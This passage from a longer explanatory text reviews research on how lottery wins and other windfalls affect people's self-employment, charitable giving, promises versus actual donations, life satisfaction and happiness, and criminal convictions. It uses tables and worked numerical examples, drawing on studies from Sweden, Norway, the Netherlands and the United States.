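Younger winners may have lacked the money to start a business before their win, or they may have been unable to live on what a small business would earn. The American evidence supports the second explanation. Among employees, an extra $100,000 raised the chance of moving into self-employment that paid $15,000 a year or less from 3 percent to about 3.5 percent, but had no effect on moves into better-paid self-employment. If start-up money had been the main obstacle, poorer winners should have responded more than richer ones, and they didn't. Many of these winners probably wanted to be their own boss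 and no longer needed the business to support them.

The Canadian results are consistent with this, since d'Astous and colleagues found that younger winners' incorporated companies did not grow after a win, although profits from their unincorporated businesses rose. Swedish winners, by contrast, earned less from self-employment and were no more likely to take it up. Swedes may be less likely to want to run a business, or they may face fewer financial obstacles to starting one, and the lottery records alone can't show which.

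## Giving after a windfall

Working less or marrying sooner mainly affects the winner's own life, so donations are better evidence of whether winners' concern for other people has changed. In Norway, winners of large cash prizes gave more to charity than before, and the increase lasted for years. In experiments with smaller sums, people also gave away a good part of the money they received. But people promised more from a prize they might win than others gave from a prize they had just won. This gap is some of the best evidence that people choose differently once money is theirs, though it is small and has explanations other than a change in values.

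### Norwegian winners' donations

Kotsadam and Somville found that Ethiopian lottery winners gave no larger a share of their income than losers did, but the winners could not easily spend their new wealth. Norwegian winners received cash, so they could choose how much to give away. In *Transitory Income Windfalls and Charitable Giving*, Geys and Sørensen (2025) used official Norwegian records from 1993 to 2021 to compare donations by people who had won different amounts at different times.

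Norwegian charities report donations to the tax authorities, so researchers don't have to rely on what people remember or choose to disclose. The records leave out money given to relatives, coins put in collecting tins and volunteering. Researchers using them could therefore miss a winner who became more generous only towards her own family.

Small wins had no meaningful effect on donations. After wins of more than $10,000, people became more likely to donate and gave larger amounts, and those who donated gave a larger share of their yearly income. All three increases were long-lasting.

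The pattern helps to rule out some explanations. If people gave because winning put them in a good mood, their donations should have fallen back once the excitement passed. If they gave out of gratitude for their luck, small winners should have given a little more too. But the evidence on small wins is probably older than the rest, because Norwegian lottery companies reported prizes above 10,000 kroner until 2006 and only those above 100,000 since 2007, according to Geys and Sørensen's study of turnout.

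Geys and Sørensen's explanation is that people think of a large windfall as a long-term addition to their yearly income. This fits older evidence. Randolph, in *Dynamic Income, Progressive Taxes, and the Timing of Charitable Contributions*, followed US tax returns for ten years and found that people smooth their giving when their income changes temporarily. They seem to base their giving on what they can afford in the long run.

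Suppose a man gives 1 percent of his income to charity and wins $100,000. If he treats the prize as one year's income, he gives an extra $1,000 that year and then goes back to his usual amount. If he spreads it over 20 years at 2 percent interest, it adds about $6,000 a year to his income, so he gives an extra $60 a year. Spread the same way, a $5,000 prize would raise his yearly donation by only $3, which no researcher could detect. Small wins could therefore have no visible effect on his giving even if he cared about charity as much as before.

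The share of income that winners donate could have risen without winners becoming more generous. Suppose a woman earns 400,000 kroner a year and gives away 4,000, or 1 percent. She then wins a million kroner and thinks of it as an extra 60,000 a year. If she still gives 1 percent of what she regards as her income, she gives 4,600. Her recorded income in the years after the win is still about 400,000 kroner, so she appears to give 1.15 percent. If she also works less, as many winners do, that share rises further.

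In the same example, she could have become somewhat more selfish without giving less. Her resources have grown by 15 percent, so her donations would fall below 4,000 kroner only if the share she was willing to give fell by more than about 13 percent. Since Norwegian winners' donations rose, a large fall in their concern for others is unlikely, but a small fall is possible despite the increase.

Some winners who would otherwise have given nothing also began to donate. They may have come to care about a cause, or they may have cared about it for years and thought they couldn't afford to help. In the turnout study's data for 2009 to 2021, the median among prizes above 100,000 kroner was 250,000 kroner, about 60 percent of the median yearly income. A sum like that could easily make a regular donation seem affordable for the first time.

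### Spending a $10,000 gift

Researchers can also give people money and watch how they use it. For *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) used funds from two wealthy donors to give $10,000 each to 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, the recipients spent over $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity.

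Psychologists and economists have run hundreds of games in which people divide a small sum, often $10 or less, and Big Think reports that players give away about 28 percent on average. That figure is not directly comparable with the 64 percent, because players in most of the games lose whatever they give away, while a purchase that benefits others may also benefit the buyer, as a family holiday or a new roof does. Donations to charity, which are closer to giving in the games, came to about 17 percent. Some of the other $4,700 probably went to friends and relatives as outright gifts, so the most comparable figure is somewhere between 17 and 64 percent.

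The experiment's rules may also have encouraged generosity, because recipients had to spend the money within three months and could not save it for old age. Suppose a woman normally spends $9,000 on herself every three months. An extra dollar for herself is worth less to her the more she already spends, so we can set its value at 1 divided by her spending. She values each dollar for charity at 1/15,000, however much she gives. Normally she donates nothing, because an extra dollar for herself is worth 1/9,000, which is more than 1/15,000. She would start donating only once her spending on herself reached $15,000.

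If she then has to spend another $10,000 within three months, she will spend $6,000 of it on herself. That brings her own spending to $15,000, where a dollar for charity is worth as much to her as another dollar for herself, so she donates the remaining $4,000. With the same values, she would donate nothing if she could spread the money over 20 years, because it would add only about $150 to each three months' spending.

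A recipient could partly get around the deadline by living on the gift and saving her salary. But this works only up to the amount she would have spent anyway, and $10,000 is far more than most people in Kenya or Indonesia spend in three months.

The recipients may also have been more idealistic than most people. According to Big Think, the researchers recruited them through the social media channels of TED, which is best known for its online talks, by inviting people to apply for a vaguely described "mystery" experiment. The experiment took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people needed help and recipients had fewer ways to spend money on themselves. And because the $10,000 was a gift from strangers, recipients may have felt that they should pass some of it on.

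Dwyer and colleagues tested whether people were generous in order to look good. They asked half the recipients to share their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. They predicted that publicity would increase generosity, but the two groups spent similarly. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 SD, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 SD. Even the private group knew that the research team would learn about their spending.

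Even without these problems, the experiment would show how generous people were with the money, not whether the money changed them. To find that out, researchers need to know what people would have chosen before they had it.

### How promises change with the size of the prize

In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked 516 people to promise a fraction of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won it. The prize was €5 for 177 of them, €100 for 168 and €1,000 for 171. The largest prize was about a month's salary for people of their age.

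As the prize grew, people promised to give away more money but a smaller share of the prize. They still promised about 20 percent of €1,000, or €200 on average. About as many people promised half of a €1,000 prize as half of a €5 prize. But giving away the whole prize, the most common choice in experiments on charitable donations, disappeared as the prizes grew.

A person with stable values could give away all of a €5 prize but only a fifth of a €1,000 prize, because €5 buys a sandwich and €1,000 might pay the rent. The smaller fractions therefore don't mean that larger prizes made anyone more selfish. Each person saw only one prize, and the three groups differed mainly in what the money could do for them.

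The results matter for predicting what people will do with large sums from what they do with small ones. Brañas-Garza and colleagues note that in the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide some money and the other must accept, players give away about 30 percent on average. If the recipient is a charity, more than 20 percent of players donate everything. Those players care more about the charity than about a few euros, but their choices are very weak evidence of what they would do with a month's pay.

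The number of people who promised half hardly changed between prizes of €5 and €1,000, so some people may follow a rule of equal sharing whatever the amount. They might not stick to it with a million euros, because sharing equally costs more as the prize grows.

The participants also made their promises before the draw, when a promise would cost them money only if they won. Winners might have given less if the researchers had asked them after they had the money.

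### Promising before a draw and giving after it

Few studies of lottery winners could detect a reversal like that of the man who, once he had the cash, preferred a boat to paying his brother's debts. In *Ex-ante Commitments to “Give if you Win” Exceed Donations After a Win?*, Kellner, Reinstein and Riener (2018) looked for reversals in charitable giving, using small prizes and real donations.

Researchers ran five experiments in Britain and Germany in which people got a chance to win a prize by doing something such as filling in a survey. Just before the draw, the researchers asked a random group how much they would donate to charity if they won. The others learned the result first, and the researchers then asked the winners how much they would donate. The draw came within moments of the decision, so the two groups differed in whether they had won yet but hardly at all in how long they had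 to wait. The researchers asked each person only once.

The table shows the percentage of people who donated and the average percentage of the money they donated. The German students had an even chance of winning the prize, and the British adults had either an even chance or a 10 percent chance. The laboratory figures are percentages of the €14 that a winner had in total.

| Participants | Number | Prize | Promised something before | Gave something after | Average promise before | Average gift after |
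|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British adults who were not students | 240 | £10 | 60 | 40 | 19 | 10 |
| University of Essex students and staff | 460 | £10 voucher | 56 | 50 | 27 | 25 |
| Essex students in a careers survey | 375 | £20 voucher | 31 | 31 | 9 | 7 |
| German students in a laboratory | 129 | €7 on top of €7 | 74 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Users of a Valentine's card website | 159 | £20 to £30 restaurant voucher | 35 | 13 | 5 | 1 |

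The average promise was larger than the average gift in all five experiments. Across the experiments, people asked before the draw were on average 9.7 percentage points more likely to donate, from a base of 43 percent. They also committed 3.5 percentage points more of the prize (confidence interval 1.1 to 6.0, p = 0.004), from a base of 13.8 percent, which makes their donations about 25 percent larger.

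Across all 1,363 people, the average promise was 17 percent and the average gift was 15 percent, a gap of only 2 points. This understates the effect in the same way that pooling different lotteries does. Students in the careers survey had only a 25 percent chance of winning, so most of them had made promises and few had won. They were also less generous than average, which pulls down the average promise more than the average gift.

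The gap between promises and winners' gifts varies in size. It is large among the British adults, whose promises were nearly twice as large as the winners' gifts, and among users of the Valentine's website. In the two Essex experiments with automatic deductions, which include more than half of all participants, the difference could easily be chance. Kellner and colleagues published their plans in advance for the experiment with British adults and the larger Essex one, and only the first found a clear effect. The researchers suggest that asking early may work best on people who aren't students.

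These experiments are the most direct test of whether people know what they will do with new money. Researchers randomly chose who answered before the draw, so the two groups had the same values on average. The prize and the charities were also the same for both groups, and the donations were real. Studies that compare one group's plans with another group's behavior, such as the comparison of Israeli workers with American winners who quit their jobs, have none of these advantages.

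Strictly speaking, the participants made commitments rather than predictions. But if their preferences were stable, the two groups should have donated the same amount. Suppose that someone wins w with probability p and otherwise gets l, and that she chooses a donation g to make before the draw, which she will pay only if she wins. She maximises

p × [u(w − g) + ω(g)] + (1 − p) × u(l)

Here u is how much she values money for herself and ω is how much she values giving. The last part doesn't contain g, so her donation can't affect it. The probability p multiplies everything in the square brackets, so it doesn't change which g is best. So she should choose the g that maximises u(w − g) + ω(g), which is the same choice she faces after winning. The gap between promises and gifts means at least some people don't choose this way.

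### Why people promise more than they give

The gap may reflect a change in values, if winning made people care less about the charity. Kellner and colleagues focus on two other explanations, in which people care about it as much as before.

Loss aversion means that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. Whether a donation feels like a loss depends on what the donor compares it with, which economists call a reference point. In Kellner and colleagues' model, keeping an amount x feels like

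u(x) if x is at least as large as the reference point π

u(x) − δ × [u(π) − u(x)] if x is smaller than π

where δ is the extra pain of falling short. The researchers assume that people compare what they keep with what they currently expect to have. Someone with a 50 percent chance of £10 expects £5 on average. If she promises to donate £2 from a win, she would still keep £8, which is more than £5, so the donation doesn't feel like a loss. Once she has won, she expects to have £10, and keeping £8 feels like losing £2.

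If u(x) = x and δ = 1, promising £2 before the draw lowers her satisfaction from the money by 2 units. After the draw, keeping all £10 gives her 10 units and keeping £8 gives her 8 − (10 − 8), or 6, so the same donation lowers her satisfaction by 4. If helping the charity with £2 is worth 3 units to her both times, she will make the promise before the draw but refuse to donate after it.

Whether her values are stable in this example is debatable. She ranks "£8 for me and £2 for charity" above "£10 for me" before the draw and below it afterwards, though she has learned nothing new about the charity. On a strict reading, her ranking has changed. But if we count her feelings as part of the outcome, keeping £8 after holding £10 differs from keeping £8 after expecting £5, and she has not reversed her ranking. Either way, her sense of what was hers changed, and this could happen to people who care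 deeply about others.

The explanation also depends on how quickly people get used to money. If the woman still thought of £5 as normal just after winning £10, she would give as much as she had promised. The explanation therefore fits Kellner and colleagues' results only if her reference point moves almost at once. People who receive money slowly, or who have expected it for years, might show no gap between what they promise and what they give.

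The other explanation is that people donate partly to show others, or themselves, that they are generous. A promise is a cheap way to do this because the person may never have to pay. Suppose a selfish man would pay up to £2 to seem generous. If donations are certain, a generous woman has to give more than £2 to distinguish herself from him. If each has only a 50 percent chance of having to pay, a £4 promise would cost him £2 on average, so she has to promise more than £4.

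At a 10 percent chance of winning, he would be willing to promise £20, twice the whole prize. If this were the main reason for the gap, people with a small chance of winning should promise the most. Kellner and colleagues tested this by giving 80 of the British adults a 10 percent chance and another 80 a 50 percent chance. The 10 percent group promised about €0.60 more than winners gave, and the 50 percent group about €0.96 more, the opposite of the order expected under this theory. The difference between the two groups isn't significant, but the researchers could rule out promises 40 percent larger at the lower odds.

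Some people might also have hoped that a generous promise would bring them luck. The researchers told participants that the result was already decided by chance before they chose. They also found no sign that religious people responded differently, though they had too few participants to be sure. A good mood after winning can't explain the gap, because it should have made winners give more. Winners were about three quarters of a standard deviation happier than losers in the two experiments that measured happiness, but this didn't appear to increase their donations. Kellner and colleagues cite a survey by Kuhn and colleagues (2011), in which households with larger lottery winnings were no more likely to donate their fee for taking part.

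### Whether winners keep their promises

To test whether winning made people care less about charity, Kellner and colleagues unexpectedly let the winners among the British adults change the amount they had promised to donate. None of the 30 winners who had promised something reduced the amount, and four increased it. Two of the 19 who had promised nothing decided to donate.

None of the 30 people who had promised a donation withdrew, which is hard to explain if winning changed their values. Among these British adults, 60 percent of those asked before the draw promised a donation, but only 40 percent of those asked after winning gave one. If winning had made the first group like the second, about a third of those who had promised, or ten of the 30, would have lost interest. The chance that none would withdraw would then be about one in 200,000.

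But people may have kept their promises because they would have been embarrassed to break them, even anonymously and only moments later. Some of them may have wanted the money more after winning but felt bound by what they had promised. The results can't distinguish this from unchanged preferences, since people would leave their donations alone in either case.

Fewer people kept their promises when doing so took more effort. On the Valentine's website, winners had to make the donation themselves, and only 12 of the 20 who had promised to donate did. Forgetfulness and laziness may account for some of the broken promises. Kellner and colleagues also describe an experiment by Andreoni and Serra-Garcia in which nearly half of the students who had pledged $5 went back on their pledge a week later. Those students had only agreed that the experimenters could ask them again, which is a weaker commitment,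 and they had a week to think of other uses for the money.

Asking early had the most effect on people who were less inclined to give, whom Kellner and colleagues identified by using characteristics such as age and gender to predict how much each person would donate after winning. Overall, it moved some people from giving nothing to giving a moderate amount, but it did not increase the number of very large donations. Among the British adults, those who had not given to charity in the past year were 34 percentage points less likely to donate in the experiment. Existing generosity therefore mattered more than whether people had already won, which made a difference of 20 points.

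The prizes in these experiments were far too small to change anybody's life. An extra £10 lets a person do almost nothing new, so the gap between promised and actual giving must come from having the money in hand, or from how easy it is to promise, rather than from greater capability. The gap could grow with the prize, because a winner of £1 million has far more to lose by keeping her word, or shrink, because she could give away £100,000 and still be richer than she had ever expected. Kellner and colleagues called for trials with larger sums to find out.

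Some people who may become rich already promise to give away part of the money. The charity Founders Pledge asks technology entrepreneurs to commit at least 2 percent of what they earn from selling their companies. Kellner and colleagues report that by March 2018 it had recorded 1,200 pledges worth $419 million, and 31 donations worth $13 million from founders who had sold. Because the pledges are legally binding, founders who came to care less about charity after the sale would still have to pay, so the donations alone can't show whether any founders came to care less.

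## Winners' satisfaction and happiness

Evidence from Sweden shows that lottery winners stay more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, though the money has a smaller effect on their mood. People in the donation experiments may have got used to a small prize within moments, and many psychologists have believed that people get used to large prizes too, ending up no happier than before because their wants grow along with their means. If so, money would seem to change what people want. This belief became famous largely because of a small American study from 1978, but the Swedish evidence is much better.

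### The 1978 study of Illinois winners

In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Everyone rated their past, present and expected future happiness. On a five-point scale, present happiness averaged 4.00 among the winners, 3.82 in the comparison group and 2.96 among the accident victims.

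Brickman had already proposed that people judge their lives against their own recent past. In an example from Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a winner who starts having caviar for breakfast enjoys it at first but soon finds it ordinary. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill because people keep striving but end up no happier.

Later accounts overstated the findings. The psychologist Ed Diener wrote in an influential 1984 review that lottery winners were no happier than other people and that quadriplegics were no less happy. In a 2004 TED talk since watched millions of times, the psychologist Dan Gilbert said that winners and paraplegics were equally happy after a year. Collins (2018), in *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?*, quotes Gilbert's later correction and points out that his slide put both groups at 50 on a scale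 that ran to 70, not the scale used in the study. Gilbert also admitted the mistake in *TED All-Stars*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist.

The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* cites the study as evidence that winning the lottery can't bring happiness. According to the University of Warwick's *How to Win the Lottery (Happily)*, reporters also use it as scientific support for the "curse of the lottery", which they blame when a big winner ends up divorced or destitute.

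The study was too small to show that winners gained nothing. Lindqvist and colleagues' conversion of the results to a common scale implies that the winners were about 0.17 SD happier than the comparison group. With 22 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.3 SD, so the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly −0.4 to 0.7 SD. A gain of 0.7 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of happiness to the 76th, so the results are compatible with a large improvement.

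On the same scale, the accident victims were about 0.8 SD less happy than the comparison group, which is the difference between the 50th percentile and the 21st. This result does not support the idea that people adapt completely to paralysis.

The study also had problems that a larger sample would not have solved. The researchers picked the comparison group from phone books rather than from lottery players who had lost, and players may differ from other people in how happy they are. They also questioned everyone only once, so they could not tell whether the winners had adapted, meaning that they had become happier and then fallen back. Even if the winners had been exactly as happy as the comparison group, they might never have become happier in the first place.

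The prizes averaged about $1.18 million in 2011 prices, far more than in later studies of winners' wellbeing, so Replication Index's further objection that the winnings were modest is mistaken.

### How satisfied Swedish winners are

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini measured wellbeing in the same 2016 survey that asked Swedish winners about politics and morals, 5 to 22 years after they had played. *The Review of Economic Studies* published the study in 2020, and the figures here come from the 2018 version. The researchers chose four main outcomes in advance:

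- **Life satisfaction:** how satisfied people are with their lives these days, from 0 to 10.
- **Happiness:** how happy they would say they are, all things considered, from 0 to 10.
- **Mental health:** how often they had experienced 12 good or bad feelings in the past two weeks.
- **Financial satisfaction:** how satisfied they are with their own finances, from 1 to 6.

| Outcome | Effect of $100,000 (SD) | Standard error | p-value, adjusted for four outcomes |
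|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.392 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.397 |
| Financial satisfaction | 0.067 | 0.012 | below 0.001 |

Winners of larger prizes were more satisfied with their finances and their lives. The effect on life satisfaction is modest. If the effect is proportional to the prize, winning $400,000 raises life satisfaction by about 0.15 SD, or 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The same prize raises happiness by an estimated 0.11 points, though this difference could be due to chance.

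Money affects winners' life satisfaction and happiness differently, which is surprising because people who are satisfied with their lives usually also call themselves happy (the correlation between the two answers is 0.86). Lindqvist and colleagues could rule out that the two effects were equal (p < 0.001), even though the confidence intervals overlap. The difference between the effects is more certain than either effect alone because the same people answered both questions. If the big winners happened to be cheerful people, both estimates would be too high by a similar amount, so the difference between them would change little.

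Questions about happiness and satisfaction may prompt people to think about different things. In *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, Lindqvist suggests that people who rate their happiness think about how they feel at the moment, while satisfaction is more about "having what you think you can demand of life." Results were similar in Addis Ababa, where people who won homes were more satisfied but no less psychologically distressed.

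### How long the effect lasts

The effect on life satisfaction does not appear to fade over time. Among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, winning $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.058 SD (p = 0.004) and happiness by 0.038 SD (p = 0.062). Both estimates are larger than the averages for all winners, but earlier winners may differ from later ones in other ways.

The effect on financial satisfaction declined over the years, as expected if winners gradually spend their prizes. The effect on life satisfaction did not, which is odd because financial satisfaction seems to explain most of the overall gain. When the researchers compared people equally satisfied with their finances, the effect of $100,000 on life satisfaction fell by 73 percent, to about 0.010 SD. Some benefits, such as a paid-off house, may outlast the cash, or the difference in trends may be due to chance.

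The 73 percent figure has its own weakness, because the lottery randomly assigned wins but not satisfaction with finances. A winner who became more contented in general might rate both her finances and her life more highly without one causing the other. However, she should then be more satisfied with other things too, and the researchers found no clear effect on satisfaction with health, friends, relatives, home, neighbourhood or Swedish society. Satisfaction with spare time rose slightly, which makes sense because winners work less.

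### Richer and poorer Swedes

The researchers compared these effects with income gradients, as they did for political views. For life satisfaction and financial satisfaction, the lottery effect was about as large as the gradient, so money could explain why richer Swedes are more satisfied with their lives. For happiness and mental health, the effect was only about a third of the gradient, so most of the difference between richer and poorer people in these measures probably has other causes.

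Researchers who study happiness often assume that it rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds the same amount. On that assumption, the Swedish estimates imply that doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.26 standard deviations and happiness by about 0.11.

Among the poorest third of respondents, the lottery effects were significantly smaller than the gradients for all four outcomes. Illness or job loss can make someone both poor and unhappy, and a prize replaces the income but doesn't cure the illness.

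### Dutch winners and their neighbours

A Dutch study seems to contradict the Swedish results. Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postal code at random and gives cash to every participant who lives there, along with a new BMW. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues surveyed winning households and their neighbors for *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (2011). Six months after the draw, winners were no happier than other participants.

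The Dutch estimate is too imprecise to conflict with the Swedish one. Kuhn and colleagues studied 223 Dutch winners, whose prizes averaged about $22,500. Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that the Dutch effect on happiness is −0.112 SD per $100,000, with a standard error of 0.216. The confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.31, and the Swedish estimate for happiness, 0.016, is well inside it. Kuhn and colleagues would have needed roughly 1,400 times as many winners to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. They also measured happiness, and the Swedish prizes had no clear effect on happiness either.

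The studies also differ in timing, since the Swedes had won at least five years earlier. If happiness rises after a win and then fades, the Dutch winners should have been happier than the Swedish ones. They didn't seem to be, but the Dutch upper limit of 0.31 allows for an early effect nearly twenty times the Swedish one. Neither study can show whether happiness peaks soon after a win.

Other studies have reported large benefits from small prizes. Gardner and Oswald, in *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, followed Britons who won between £1,000 and £120,000, and found that their mental health had improved by 1.4 points on a standard questionnaire after two years. Scaled to $100,000, that is almost 3 SD, while the Swedish data rule out anything above 0.044 SD. Chance probably explains much of a result this large, as with the British study of voting. Oswald and Winkelmann, in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*,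 found that German winners became more satisfied with their incomes, which fits the Swedish results better.

Dutch winners used their prizes in ways that fit stable preferences. The vast majority of those who won a BMW converted it to cash. Before the draw, they presumably preferred to spend that much money on other things, and winning the car did not change their minds. Kuhn and colleagues found that winning had little effect on spending except on cars and other durable goods, which, like savings, spread the benefit of a prize over several years.

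The economist Blattman quotes an earlier version of the study, which found that having an immediate neighbour win the lottery raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by nearly 7 percentage points and made its main car about half a year newer on average. These households received no lottery money, so a larger budget can't explain the purchases.

One possible reason is that people care about how their car compares with their neighbours'. Suppose a man feels embarrassed whenever his car is more than three years older than his neighbour's. While both cars are eight years old, he is content to keep his. When the neighbour wins the lottery and buys a new one, he replaces his own. He wants a new car more than he did before, but he always cared about not falling behind. Or he may have seen the neighbour's car and learned how much better newer models are, which would change his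 beliefs rather than his values.

Some of the Swedish winners' extra satisfaction may come from being richer than the people around them. A prize makes someone richer both in absolute terms and compared with others, and Lindqvist and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two. People might gain less satisfaction if everyone they knew became richer at the same time.

### Whether wants grow with means

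The argument from adaptation goes roughly as follows. People are satisfied when they have what they want. Lottery winners can afford much more than before, yet they end up no more satisfied. So their wants must have grown as fast as their means, and people with far greater wealth would want far more still.

The Swedish results contradict the second step. Suppose that the extra satisfaction from a prize shrinks by a constant fraction r each year, as wants catch up:

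effect after t years = initial effect × (1 − r)^t

If the effect of a win on satisfaction fades by 20 percent a year, a third of it remains after 5 years and less than 1 percent after 22 years. The most recent Swedish winners should then have gained over forty times as much satisfaction per dollar as the earliest ones, but if anything the earlier winners gained more.

Faster adaptation doesn't fit either. If the effect shrinks by 60 percent a year (r = 60 percent), only 1 percent of it remains after five years. For 0.037 SD to remain by then, $100,000 would have to raise satisfaction by about 3.7 SD at first, enough to make almost any winner one of the most satisfied people in Sweden.

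Winners' wants may still have grown enough to offset part of the gain in satisfaction. If half the gain disappeared in the first two or three years and the rest was permanent, the Swedish survey would have produced the same results, because nobody in it had won recently. Very slow adaptation is also hard to rule out because the estimates for each period are imprecise.

Rising wants could also help explain why the money raised satisfaction more than mood. A winner with a large new kitchen may agree that her life has improved but still spend her evenings annoyed that the kitchen makes the rest of the house look shabby. Replication Index distinguishes this from a second kind of adaptation, in which feelings respond to change and weaken as the novelty wears off. In that case, the winner might feel little about the kitchen even though she wants nothing more.

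The second kind fits the Swedish pattern better, since rising standards should lower satisfaction at least as much as mood. But adaptation may not be needed to explain the pattern. Mood probably depends a lot on things such as health and company, and winners were no more satisfied than other people with their health, friends or relatives. The larger effect on happiness among earlier winners also does not support the idea that a good mood slowly wears off, though mood could have returned to normal within the first five years.

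Satisfaction can fade even if people don't come to want more. Replication Index describes an experiment by Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) that randomly selected very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay to receive prefabricated houses to replace their shacks. The families became more satisfied with their quality of life, but this gain disappeared within about 28 months, while they remained more satisfied with their housing. If they had begun to want better houses, their satisfaction with their housing should have faded first. More likely, they thought less about the house when judging their lives as a whole.

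### What satisfaction scores leave out

Even if Swedish winners had ended up no more satisfied than before, this would not prove that their values had changed. Suppose a woman wants to pay off her debts, then buy a reliable car, then own a cottage by a lake, in that order. After a win she pays the debts and buys the car, and soon she is as impatient for the cottage as she once was to clear her debts. Her ranking of outcomes is the same, even though her wants seem new. Before she won, she would already have ranked "no debts, a car and a cottage" above "no debts and a car", and the win only moved her further up that ranking.

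Lasting satisfaction does not prove that values stayed the same either, because it measures how well a person's life meets her standards and says little about what those standards are. Suppose a man's satisfaction is

w × (satisfaction with money) + (1 − w) × (satisfaction with everything else)

where w is how much he cares about money. Before a win, his w is 0.3 and he rates his money at 6 and everything else at 8, so his overall satisfaction is 7.4. The prize raises his rating for money to 8, and his overall satisfaction rises to 8. If the prize also made him care twice as much about money, so that w became 0.6, his overall satisfaction would still be 8. A researcher who saw only the overall scores could not tell whether he had become more materialistic.

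In the Swedish survey, winning had almost no effect on whether people thought money indispensable for happiness, which is some evidence that winning did not make money more important to them. If it did, financial satisfaction should predict life satisfaction more strongly among winners of large prizes, which researchers could also test.

People also care about things that do not make them more satisfied. A daughter who gives up her job to nurse her father may report lower satisfaction for years and still be sure she would make the same choice again. If she then won $500,000 and hired a nurse, her reported satisfaction might rise whether or not she still cared about her father as much. To find out, a researcher would have to ask whether she would still nurse him herself if no one else could do it as well.

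## Lawbreaking, honesty and investment risk

Researchers have also looked at court and prison records, because winners' satisfaction with their lives is a poor guide to whether they still follow the rules. The records showed no clear change in lawbreaking after a win in Sweden or the United States. Some psychologists have argued that rich people are less honest than others, but larger studies mostly failed to confirm this, and none of them assigned wealth at random. Swedish winners kept a smaller share of their savings in stocks after winning. People whose attitude to risk hadn't changed would do the same, so this doesn't necessarily mean that winners became more cautious.

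### Convictions and prison sentences

American men in the lowest tenth by income are 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence over five years as men in the highest tenth. In Sweden they are 20 times as likely. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) used lotteries to test how much of this difference comes from money.

Economic theory doesn't predict whether a prize will raise or lower crime. A winner has less need to steal and more to lose by going to prison, but he can also afford more drugs, and a fine hurts him less.

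For Sweden, the researchers linked about 281,000 players of four lotteries to the national register of convictions, and published their plan before combining the two sets of data. For the United States, they linked tax records of lottery wins to records of time in state and federal prisons. They didn't know how many tickets the Americans had bought, so they compared 1.17 million people who won between 2011 and 2014 with about 875,000 who won eight years later. The effect of a large prize is then

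(imprisonment among large winners − imprisonment among small winners) − (the same difference among future winners)

Suppose 1.0 percent of large winners and 1.2 percent of small winners go to prison after winning. This difference would suggest that larger prizes prevent some crime, unless the two groups differed by the same 0.2 points before they won. In that case, the difference comes from who plays which game, and the money has no effect.

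The table shows the results for the seven years after a win. The effects are in percentage points per $100,000, after tax.

| | Sweden, any conviction | United States, prison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people affected | 3.77% | 1.15% |
| Effect of $100,000 | 0.187 | 0.043 |
| Standard error | 0.150 | 0.058 |
| Largest reduction within the confidence interval | 0.107 | 0.071 |
| Largest increase within the confidence interval | 0.48 | 0.16 |

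Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, and both are much too small to explain why poorer people commit more crime. Swedes with 10 percent more income have a risk of conviction that is 0.30 to 0.39 percentage points lower. Cesarini and colleagues converted prizes to yearly income and ruled out that 10 percent more income from a prize lowers the risk by more than 0.08 points, about a quarter of that difference. In the United States, the corresponding difference is 0.09 to 0.10 points, and they ruled out a reduction of more than 0.04 points.

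The American winners were more likely than other Americans of the same age and sex to have been in prison, which counts against the idea that lottery players are simply too law-abiding for money to make a difference. The researchers also found no clear benefit from winning among the tenth of Swedish players with the highest predicted risk of crime, 62 percent of whom already had a criminal record. Among the poorest and highest-risk groups in both countries, the only significant result was a rise in convictions among the poorest tenth of Swedish players, which could easily be chance given how many groups the researchers tested.

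Some earlier studies found that financial support does reduce crime, for example among people just out of prison. But recipients often lost the support if they committed another serious crime, which gave them a new reason to obey the law. A lottery prize doesn't create this incentive, because winners keep the money even if they break the law.

### Whether winners' scruples weakened

Cesarini and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether money prevents crime. But if wealth corrupts people, crime should rise, so the upper limits of their estimates matter more here. In both countries, the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 13 percent of the usual rate for each $100,000 won. A large moral decline is therefore unlikely, at least in behaviour that leads to a conviction, but a moderate one is possible.

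Two opposite changes could also cancel out. Suppose that having less need for money lowers a winner's risk of conviction by 5 percent, while weaker scruples raise it by 5 percent. The total would stay the same even though her values had changed. In that case, crimes for economic gain should fall relative to crimes with no financial motive, such as most violence. The Swedish estimates show no such pattern:

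| Type of crime | Usual rate (%) | Effect of $100,000 (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic gain | 0.95 | 0.028 | 0.079 |
| Violence | 0.64 | 0.019 | 0.076 |
| Drugs | 0.32 | −0.044 | 0.029 |
| Traffic | 2.24 | −0.012 | 0.111 |

These estimates are too imprecise to rule out effects that partly cancel each other out. There is also one hint of an increase in crime. When the researchers left out prizes above $595,000, each $100,000 won significantly raised the risk of conviction (p = 0.046), and the risk of a fine rose too. This was one of many checks, and the result for all prizes wasn't significant.

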